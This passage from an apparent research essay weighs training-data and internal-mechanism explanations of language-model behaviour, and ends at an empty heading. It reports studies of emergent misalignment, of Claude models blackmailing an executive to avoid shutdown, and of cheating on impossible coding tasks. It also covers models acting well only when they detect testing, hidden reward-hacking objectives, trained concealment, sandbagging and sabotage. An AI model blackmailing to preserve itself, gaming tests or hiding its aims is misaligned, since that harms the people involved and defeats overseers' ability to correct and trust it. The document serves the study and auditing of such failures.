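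## Behaviours explained both from training and from inside

For a few behaviours, researchers have found both a cause in the training data and a mechanism inside the network. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, and even if both findings are correct, the data may not have produced that particular mechanism.

Suppose an engineer finds an attention head in the supermarket's assistant that seems to determine whether it answers in cups or grams. She would have to train the model on other recipes and examine the head again to show that American recipes produced it, and ablate the head to show that it affects the answer. Even if both experiments succeed, the recipes might cause most of the answers in cups through some other part of the network. Statisticians call this a question of *mediation*, and she could test it by training on the American recipes while preventing the head from changing.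 If the assistant still learns to answer in cups, the recipes don't act mainly through that head.

### The text that builds induction heads

Researchers understand induction heads, which continue repeated patterns such as "Marta Veld", better than most parts of a language model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text behind them with a modified influence function, which estimates how giving one training example more weight would change a single attention head:

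influence of z on the head = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f

f is a score for how well the head does its job, and it replaces the loss on the query. The gradients and the Hessian, H, cover only the head's weights instead of the whole network's. The minus sign is there because the formula describes giving an example more weight, which moves the head's weights against the gradient of that example's loss.

Suppose a made-up head has a single weight, the loss on z has a slope of −6, f has a slope of 2, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −(−6) · ¼ · 2 = 3. This is positive, so giving z more weight in training would strengthen the head.

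To score an induction head, Chen and colleagues gave the model the same block of random tokens twice in a row. Wherever the current token had appeared before, the score f measured how strongly the head's output promoted the token that had followed it the previous time. Memorised phrases can't raise this score, because the tokens are random.

The formula leaves out some of a training example's influence, because an example could also help an induction head by improving the earlier head it relies on. The researchers considered adding up the influence along the whole path but thought this would introduce too much noise.

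An influence score is only an estimate, so the researchers tested it by retraining four Pythia models, which had 14 million to 160 million weights, with the official settings, data order and seeds. They analysed only the part of training in which the head forms. For the smallest model, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered 1,024,000 pieces of text. In some runs, they left out the updates from roughly the most influential tenth of those pieces. In others, they inserted extra copies. They also deleted and repeated random pieces for comparison.

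Deleting the influential text delayed or suppressed the head, repeating it made the head form sooner, and the random changes had little effect. But the runs with deleted and repeated text ended with heads of about the same strength. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the text during the critical stretch, the head's score still rose.

Particular pieces of text explain why the head formed by a certain step rather than later, but not why the network has an induction head at all, because it would have developed one without them. Chen and colleagues call the head's eventual formation a "collective property" of the training distribution. The influential text is necessary only for the circuit to develop that early, although they describe the deletion runs as confirming that it is necessary for the circuit to develop.

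The head appeared suddenly even though the influential pieces of text were spread evenly over training. Pieces from earlier or later stages worked about as well when the researchers swapped them in. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of ordinary text accumulates until the head appears, and that each influential piece just contributes more than an ordinary one.

Those pieces were highly repetitive, and included XML files in which the same string of characters occurs twice, computer code, documents in LaTeX (a markup language for mathematics), and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether any text with the same repeated pairs of tokens would have worked, the team built a comparison set with the same pairs and triples of tokens, and also controlled for the kind of source and how unpredictable the text was. The comparison set had a weaker effect than the influential text.

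The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential pieces and write programs to generate new text with those patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the head's score at the end of the critical stretch from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model, and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Both results used patterns taken from the smallest model. Patterns taken from the largest model raised its own score only to 0.521. This supports an explanation based on repetitive structure rather than a list of pages, which makes the explanation more proportional by Yablo's standard.

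In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues had already changed the whole distribution of the training data, though with a much simpler task. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. Their networks received a sequence of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one character to label. Transformers learned to find the label in the sequence when many of the characters were rare and characters came in bursts, with several examples of the same one in a sequence. With other data, they tended to store the labels in their weights. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't learn to use the sequence this way even from bursty data, so the architecture mattered too.

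Gautam Reddy (2023) trained a small attention network on a simplified version of this task. He found that in-context learning appeared abruptly when an induction head formed, and that it competed with memorising the labels.

Repetitive XML is a natural example of bursty text, so these results are consistent with each other. Chan's experiments give more evidence about why in-context learning develops at all, because they compared whole distributions. Chen's experiments show that repetition also matters in language models trained on real text, where it is mixed with other text.

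### From the heads to the behaviour

To find out whether the heads affect what the model writes, Chen and colleagues ablated the main induction head in the smallest model by setting its output to zero. They used random sequences in which three tokens, A B C, appeared once, followed by a gap and then A B again, and measured how far the ablation lowered the score for C. This drop followed the same course as the head's attention score during training and responded in the same way when they deleted or repeated text, so the head does help the model copy.

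They also make the broader claim that induction heads support in-context learning in ordinary text. They measure this learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, since a model that makes good use of a long text should predict late tokens better than early ones. When the researchers repeated influential text, both the induction head and this measure improved, and when they deleted it, both got worse. They describe this as direct causal evidence for their claim.

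That is too strong, because Chen and colleagues changed the data and not the heads. Repetitive text might improve in-context learning partly by training other components, and they acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible. They also cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova, who ablated induction heads and found that models became worse at learning from a few examples in the input. This is the right sort of evidence because it comes from changing the heads directly. To test whether repetitive text improves in-context learning through induction heads, researchers could add the text, ablate the heads that form, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

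The data also don't determine which head performs induction. Text selected for its influence on one induction head strengthened others too. In the largest model, some heads lost strength under the interventions while others gained it, as if they had exchanged roles. This fits the finding that the same circuit can form in different places in different training runs.

All the retraining was on small models. Chen and colleagues applied the formula to models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found influential text with recognisable patterns, but retraining at those sizes was too expensive.

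### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more widely than the training data would suggest. In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports their results as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the model's general behaviour.

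As a control, Betley's team trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the code alone doesn't explain the malicious answers, which also depend on the code appearing in a setting where it seems malicious.

This is a good training-data explanation, because changing one feature of the data changed the behaviour. But it doesn't explain why training on code should affect answers about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two possible reasons. On the *inference* account, the bad code is evidence about the kind of author the model is imitating. Training changes the model's internal representation of that author, and because the model uses the same representation for every subject, its answers change on all of them. On the other account, the broad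 change in behaviour is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whichever internal directions help with the code, and some of those directions also happen to affect other behaviour.

Both accounts depend on what was inside the model before fine-tuning. The first would fail if the model had no general representation of authors, and the second would fail if the directions that help with code had no other effects.

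*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the internal change using *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions *features* and work out their meaning from the text that activates them. The team compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to misaligned personas. One, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could help predict whether a model would show it.

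The same team found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning on several artificial datasets, and in models that had never had safety training. So the effect requires neither insecure code nor a particular kind of safety training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could undo it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and "jailbreak" personas, which people use to get around a model's safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model's rate of such answers almost back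 to normal.

These experiments show that persona features can control the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through those features, because a strong enough push in a helpful direction might cancel misbehaviour whatever its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this more directly. It identifies a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data have in common. Keeping these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without any fine-tuning produced it. Each experiment had a matched random control.

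This is the mediation test that the induction-head studies lack. The researchers kept the training data the same and blocked the suspected route in the activations, and the effect disappeared. Applying the same block to the weights did nothing, so someone who had tried only that version might have concluded that these directions were irrelevant.

The work also found that the first step of fine-tuning already pushes the model towards broad misalignment, and that how strongly it does so depends on the intent behind the data. This fits the inference account well, since the data would reveal an author's intent. But it doesn't refute the by-product account, because data with a different apparent intent also produce a different gradient.

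So a full explanation of what the insecure code did has to include a structure that was in the model before fine-tuning, as well as the fine-tuning data. Cloud's experiments on subliminal learning led to a similar conclusion, since the same numbers had different effects on student models with different starting weights.

Someone who prefers training-data explanations could reply that pretraining created the persona directions, so the explanation only has to go back to the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text associated with the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

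This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the security-course control. A document can match a feature even if it did not help create the feature, or was not in the training data at all. A model might develop much the same directions from any large body of text about people with bad motives, including history books and court reports. One could test this by pretraining small models with and without stories about villains, then fine-tuning both on insecure code.

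Vetter and colleagues also ask whether ordinary human-written text is enough to induce emergent misalignment. Testing this by fine-tuning a finished model on stories about villains couldn't establish where the model's features came from, because the fine-tuning would act on features the model already has.

### Blackmail in Claude's safety tests

Anthropic's experiments on blackmail have attracted more public attention than either of these cases. In one 2025 test, the company put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional firm. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the emails revealed that an executive was going to take the model offline and implied that he was having an affair. The researchers had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and it often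 threatened to expose the executive.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the rate at up to 96% for Opus 4. Models from many other developers also misbehaved in these tests, which suggests that the cause wasn't peculiar to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about which stage of training was responsible, because the companies use similar internet text and may also have similar gaps in their post-training.

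In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. The behaviour might have been a side effect of other training, such as training for coding ability. Or it might have come from pretraining, and post-training failed to discourage it. They concluded that the last explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model had tools and could act by itself.

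Several experiments support this conclusion. In one, Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If alignment training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

In another test, on research sabotage, Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other names than under "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. They think post-training taught the model to behave well as the character Claude, and that under another name it is more likely to continue the scenario as a dramatic story. The experiment shows that the name matters, but because it changed the prompt and not the training, it doesn't show where the behaviour under the other names came from.

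In the most relevant experiment, researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers then gave the model the same general chat training as a comparison model that had skipped the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often. With a much larger training set that included both stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

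This is good evidence that text resembling pretraining data can affect how often a model resorts to blackmail. The later training was the same in both models, so it can't explain the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also use their reinforcement learning results to argue against the other two explanations. Models trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout, and even the comparison model improved. But these runs used only a subset of tasks that target harmful behaviour, which the researchers chose because they seemed most likely to reduce it. The runs therefore couldn't show whether reinforcement learning on coding or other abilities had made Claude 4 more prone to blackmail. They are better evidence against the idea that alignment training caused the blackmail.

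A model that has only practised good behaviour in chats may not behave as well when it has tools. Separate evidence for this gap in post-training came when the team added descriptions of tools to its harmlessness exercises. Models improved somewhat faster on the tests, although the tools were of no use in the exercises.

### Examples of refusal with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix the misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of refusing. They generated thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, kept the answers in which the model didn't misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

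They then generated answers with extra instructions that encouraged the model to consider its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The examples still showed an AI declining to misbehave, but more often included its reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers got an equally good result from only 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Without the last step in preparing those conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

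So "it learned from examples of refusing to blackmail" is a poor guide to the data's effect, because two sets of examples can show the same action and affect a model very differently. "It learned from examples that give good reasons" is a better description, and the researchers found it by comparing datasets, without examining the network. They still can't fully explain some results. For example, they don't know why documents about the constitution work better than chats with the same content.

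These repairs also show little about where the blackmail originally came from, because training can suppress a behaviour whatever its source. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet in situations unlike its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than later models.

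### The claim about stories of evil AI

The Indian Express quotes a more specific claim from Anthropic's post on X, in which the company said it believed the blackmail originally came from online writing about AI that is "evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) also reported that Anthropic thought this was the reason for the blackmail. The Next Web (2026) called one reading "the simplest possible explanation", in which the model learned a pattern from its training data, the test matched the pattern, and the pattern "fired".

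The technical version is more cautious. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, much of which depicts badly behaved ones. The experiments they describe add stories about good AIs, but none removes stories about bad ones from pretraining. So even if the new stories reduce blackmail, that doesn't show that the old stories caused the blackmail.

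The model could have learned blackmail in pretraining from text about people rather than from stories about AI. The internet is full of thrillers, news reports and gossip in which cornered people use a secret as leverage. The test includes a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a model continuing such a plot might write blackmail for a human character too. If so, removing every story about an evil AI would make little difference. Researchers could test this by pretraining three small models, one on ordinary text, one without fiction about hostile AIs, and one without stories of human blackmail, and then giving all three the same post-training. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports the claim that the behaviour comes from pretraining much better than the claim that it comes from stories about evil AI.

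The explanation in The Next Web also leaves out the mechanism. "The pattern fired" is a filler term in Craver's sense. It doesn't identify what was active in the network, or explain why the same model would blackmail the executive in one run and not in the next.

### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

A month before its account of the training data, Anthropic had published a study of the inside of a different Claude model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who experience them. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations to find a direction for each emotion, which they call an *emotion vector*. (They don't claim that the model feels anything.)

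A vector derived from stories about fear might respond only to frightening words, so the researchers tried prompts that differed only in a number. In one prompt, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose increased to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

They then examined the model in a version of the blackmail test. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and peaked when the model reasoned that only seven minutes were left and decided on blackmail. When the model went back to ordinary emails, the vector's activity returned to normal.

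This is only a correlation, but the researchers also steered the model. Without steering, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector also increased blackmail, but adding a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail too.

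The vectors affected cheating as well as blackmail. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while writing calm, methodical text, so the vector can affect the model's actions without changing its tone.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, an online post, reports a similar result. Steering one model's activations towards calm reduced its blackmail rate from 67% to 13%, and steering towards desperation raised it to 80%. At twice the strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most outputs coherent, whereas random directions of that strength ruined the text. Another direction could be decoded from the activations but barely affected blackmail when added or subtracted. The post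 estimates about an 80% chance that the steering effect is real, so the result is modest support.

### Whether the two accounts of blackmail connect

Anthropic's studies do not together establish that a particular kind of pretraining text produced a representation of desperation, which then produced the blackmail. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come from pretraining and that post-training changes how they activate. This makes such a chain more plausible, but the finding is about a stage of training rather than a kind of text. A model could learn to represent desperation from letters, novels and online forums that never mention AI.

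The experiments also used different models. The emotion study used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, while the work on training data mostly used Sonnet 4, models in the smaller Haiku class, and their base models. The 22% figure in the emotion study is the early Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate, whereas the 22% in the work on training data is Sonnet 4's average over three kinds of misbehaviour.

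Researchers could connect the two accounts by training one base model with the stories about good AIs and another without them, then measuring the "desperate" vector in both during the blackmail test. If the vector is much less active in the model trained on the stories, and adding it back restores the blackmail, the stories would seem to work at least partly by reducing the vector's activity. If it is just as active in both models, the stories must affect something else, such as what the model does when the vector is active.

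The first result wouldn't be surprising, because Kutasov and colleagues wrote some of their stories to show characters who stay composed under pressure. The emotion study also proposes adding examples of healthy emotional regulation to pretraining data. Both ideas depend on this kind of text affecting the vectors and, through them, behaviour, but neither study reports an experiment that tests the whole sequence. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins left a similar gap.

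The table shows which links researchers have tested by intervention.

| Behaviour | From data to internals | From internals to behaviour | The whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated pattern | Tested. Deleting or repeating text changed when induction heads formed | Tested for copying. Ablating the head in the smallest model made the right token less likely | Partly tested. Chen and colleagues changed the data and ablated a head in the same model, but didn't measure how much of the gain in in-context learning went through such heads |
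| Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Tested for fine-tuning, which strengthened persona features. The link to stories about villains in pretraining rests on attribution | Tested. Steering persona features raised and lowered misalignment | Tested for fine-tuning. Blocking the persona directions during training prevented the broad misalignment |
| Blackmail in Claude's tests | Not tested for particular text. Stories about good AIs reduced blackmail, but their effect on the "desperate" vector is unknown | Tested. Steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate and "calm" lowered it | Not tested. The two studies used different Claude models |

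## What each kind of explanation lets people predict, change and detect

According to Anthropic, its recent models never resort to blackmail in the company's test, although nobody has traced how pretraining text leads to blackmail. An explanation with large gaps can evidently be good enough for some purposes. The supermarket might want to predict how its recipe assistant will answer an unusual request, repair a fault, find unwanted behaviour that nobody suspects, or choose between two explanations of an answer the assistant has already given.

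### Predicting answers to unfamiliar requests

Training data can help predict how well a model will handle different kinds of request. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, for example, predicted that GPT-4 would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. But training data can't be used to tell apart models that learned from the same examples, such as the hundred copies of BERT that differed widely on unfamiliar questions.

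An account of the internal mechanism should help here because it concerns one specific copy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing claims about a model's internals by making predictions from them. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. However, this is a prediction about an intervention, and the supermarket mostly wants predictions about new customers.

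Internal explanations have a mixed record with new inputs. The DeepMind team expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar text, because people could see what the classifiers relied on. This was mostly false. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a similar result in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and identified a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did it less well, so other parts of the network must also have been involved.

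None of these studies compared a prediction from training data with a prediction from internals for the same model and the same inputs. The copies of BERT would be well suited to such a comparison. One group of researchers could use the training data and another the weights to predict which copies rely on the word-overlap shortcut. The group with the data could only guess. The group with the weights might do better, since the more successful copies seem to differ internally from the rest. But a third group that tested each copy on twenty of the harder sentences would probably predict more accurately than either. Looking inside a network is therefore most useful for prediction when nobody can test the inputs that matter, or when the model behaves differently during testing.

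### Repairing a fault

Developers usually repair a model by changing its training. OpenAI removed the reward that caused the goblins, and Anthropic added examples of an AI giving good reasons for behaving well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on ten such failures, and their best methods significantly reduced the ones they targeted.

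Repairing a fault by changing the training data requires a way to measure the fault, but not necessarily an explanation of it. An agent can change the data, check the score and try again. But the score can improve while the fault remains.

According to the Google DeepMind team, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

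This repaired the test without changing the model. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests. The DeepMind team accepts that better data or fine-tuning is often enough, but thinks it is very difficult to make test scenarios realistic enough, at least in the long term. The 8% figure warrants some caution because steering has side effects and may have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal.

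Lindsey's team had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's extensive work on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for trying simple methods first. The case also shows that engineers can change a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals without a mechanistic explanation of that behaviour, just as they can change the training data without knowing why the change works.

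Some findings about a model's internals help people improve later models rather than the one studied. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, which process text without relying on ordinary attention. It also mentions that Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of examining image networks in 2013 to find a better classifier. Both improvements were to the architecture, so the internal explanations helped people choose a training set-up.

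### Finding a hidden objective

Detection is harder than repair because there may be no score that reveals the flaw. Researchers study detection with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, researchers can check the auditors' answers.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rule instead of doing the task well. They instilled the objective using synthetic documents written for the purpose, then trained the model to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

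Four results can't show how much each tool contributed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) explains that human auditors differ in skill, and that nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. So Anthropic had AI agents replay it, since every agent can start equally ignorant of the answer. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

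A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. These rates may overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic also used this game while developing them.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks for training text by its meaning, were both "key to winning". Searching the data therefore provided some of what people had hoped to get from internal analysis, but didn't make internal analysis unnecessary. The tools may also have helped each other, since an agent needs a reason to suspect a topic before searching for it, and an active feature might provide one. In one run that Anthropic describes, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then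 confirmed it.

The game probably also made data search look better than it would in ordinary use. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents written to give it its objective, so an auditor who found the right ones would have learned a lot at once. Ordinary training data may contain no such documents, especially if a behaviour comes from a reward, as OpenAI's goblins seem to have.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

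Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because a single model is a poor basis for ranking tools. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and had one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

Each behaviour appeared in four models. Two learned it from documents that described it, and two from conversations in which the assistant displayed it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. They trained half of the models using only examples of good concealment. For the other half, they also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made those models harder to audit.

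The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so the figures below are fairly generous.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
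| User sampling, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without a chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling forces it to start its answer with words the auditor has chosen. These tools are all "black-box", meaning they don't require access to the network's activations.

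The "white-box" tools, which require such access, were less successful. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

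Some individual results were much better than these averages. In one of the models that had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it found it in 15 runs with text completion and in 15 with prefilling with the helper, neither of which uses access to the inside of the network.

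The agents in this experiment couldn't search the training data, but the most successful tools seem to have worked partly by getting the model to reproduce something like it. Text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% under the two kinds of training against confession. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff because when the model had to write the user's part, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

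So the auditors relied heavily on clues about the training data, although they obtained them from the model and not from the developer's files. Examining a model's internals can also supply such clues and so lead to a training-data explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

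The experiment measured how much each tool helped this particular agent, which often had good evidence and failed to use it, so the results don't show that internals contain little useful information. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have done more with the same features. The black-box tools had the same problem until the helper model took over writing prompts.

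The results also don't show that black-box methods will be enough. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

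Detection is easier when a model doesn't hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A human working with an automated agent identified all three and didn't wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. This is reassuring about open sabotage, but it is little evidence that the same methods would find behaviour that nobody planted or aims that a model conceals. Researchers planted all the behaviours in these experiments, and narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces that may make planted behaviours easier to find.

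### When a model explains its own answer

People sometimes agree about what a model did but disagree about how it did it. Suppose the customer writes "A chef told me the answer is cups" and the assistant answers in cups. When she asks why, it replies that cups are convenient for pancakes and doesn't mention the chef. The assistant may have made up a plausible reason without using the chef's opinion at all, or the opinion may have influenced the explanation as well as the answer without being mentioned.

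*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that a transcript can't distinguish these possibilities, because both produce the same words. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, this cue raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when the models explained their choices, the two smaller ones attributed the answer to the expert less than 2% of the time, and the largest about 6% of the time.

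Training data wouldn't settle the matter. People seldom justify an answer by saying "because an expert told me", so a model could learn from their writing to leave this out, whether or not the expert's opinion affects the computation behind its explanation. More elaborate tests of behaviour don't fully solve the problem either. A researcher could change the expert's choice, keep the model's answer the same, and see whether the explanation changes. If it did, the model might simply have reread the expert's sentence, which is still in the text, without reusing any of the computation that produced the answer.

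Only internal evidence seems able to answer this question, but Eftekharizadeh found that such evidence is easy to misread. He could decode from the activations, almost perfectly, which option the expert had named. In one model, erasing the direction that carried this information had a small but clear effect on the first word of the explanation, about 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice. Erasing a similar random direction had less effect, so an ordinary control would have supported the conclusion that the explanation used the cue.

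As a stricter control, he then scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named and found a new direction by the same procedure. This direction should have carried no information about the expert's choice, but erasing it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the cue.

Copying activations from one computation into another, also a common method, gave a misleading result too. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation, and this changed the explanation's probabilities. But activations from a prompt in which the expert had named a *different* option changed them by almost the same amount (0.189 compared with 0.194). Copying in activations from another computation seems to have had this effect regardless of what they represented.

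A fourth model passed the stricter control on one test, but the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one, which could explain why it passed. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has yet shown that these explanations use the cue.

The argument that behaviour isn't enough applies to this kind of question, but not to every question about mechanisms. Williams and colleagues point out that well-chosen edge cases and patterns of error can reveal a lot about which algorithm a system uses. The pizza algorithm, for instance, has a characteristic weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Behavioural tests can distinguish two accounts that predict different behaviour for some input, but the accounts in Eftekharizadeh's example may not differ in this way.

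### Who can use these methods

A customer of the supermarket can't search the assistant's training data, and an outside auditor usually can't either, because the developers of leading models rarely publish it. Developers have the data, but Chen, Luo and Pan found that retraining a model to test what part of the data did was too expensive even at 1 billion weights. Leading models are far larger. Most claims about what pretraining text did to a large model therefore rest on smaller models or on estimates.

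Experiments on later stages of training take much less compute. Sheshadri and colleagues could make 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model because they used LoRA instead of retraining all the weights. The compute needed for retraining is therefore a serious obstacle to explaining behaviour that comes from pretraining, but less of one for behaviour that comes from fine-tuning.

Internal methods require the weights, which many companies also keep private. An auditor who can only send requests to a model can use neither kind of evidence directly and has to rely on the model's behaviour. With an open model, people often have the weights but not the training data, which is a practical reason to use internal methods.

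Even with access to the weights, explaining a model's internal mechanism takes a lot of effort. The months of work on Chinchilla covered one task, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoder and activation oracle several times before an agent could use it. Internal methods can also perform poorly. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the DeepMind team had similarly poor results when it used them for *unlearning* (removing knowledge from a model).

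### Whether mechanistic interpretability is worth the effort

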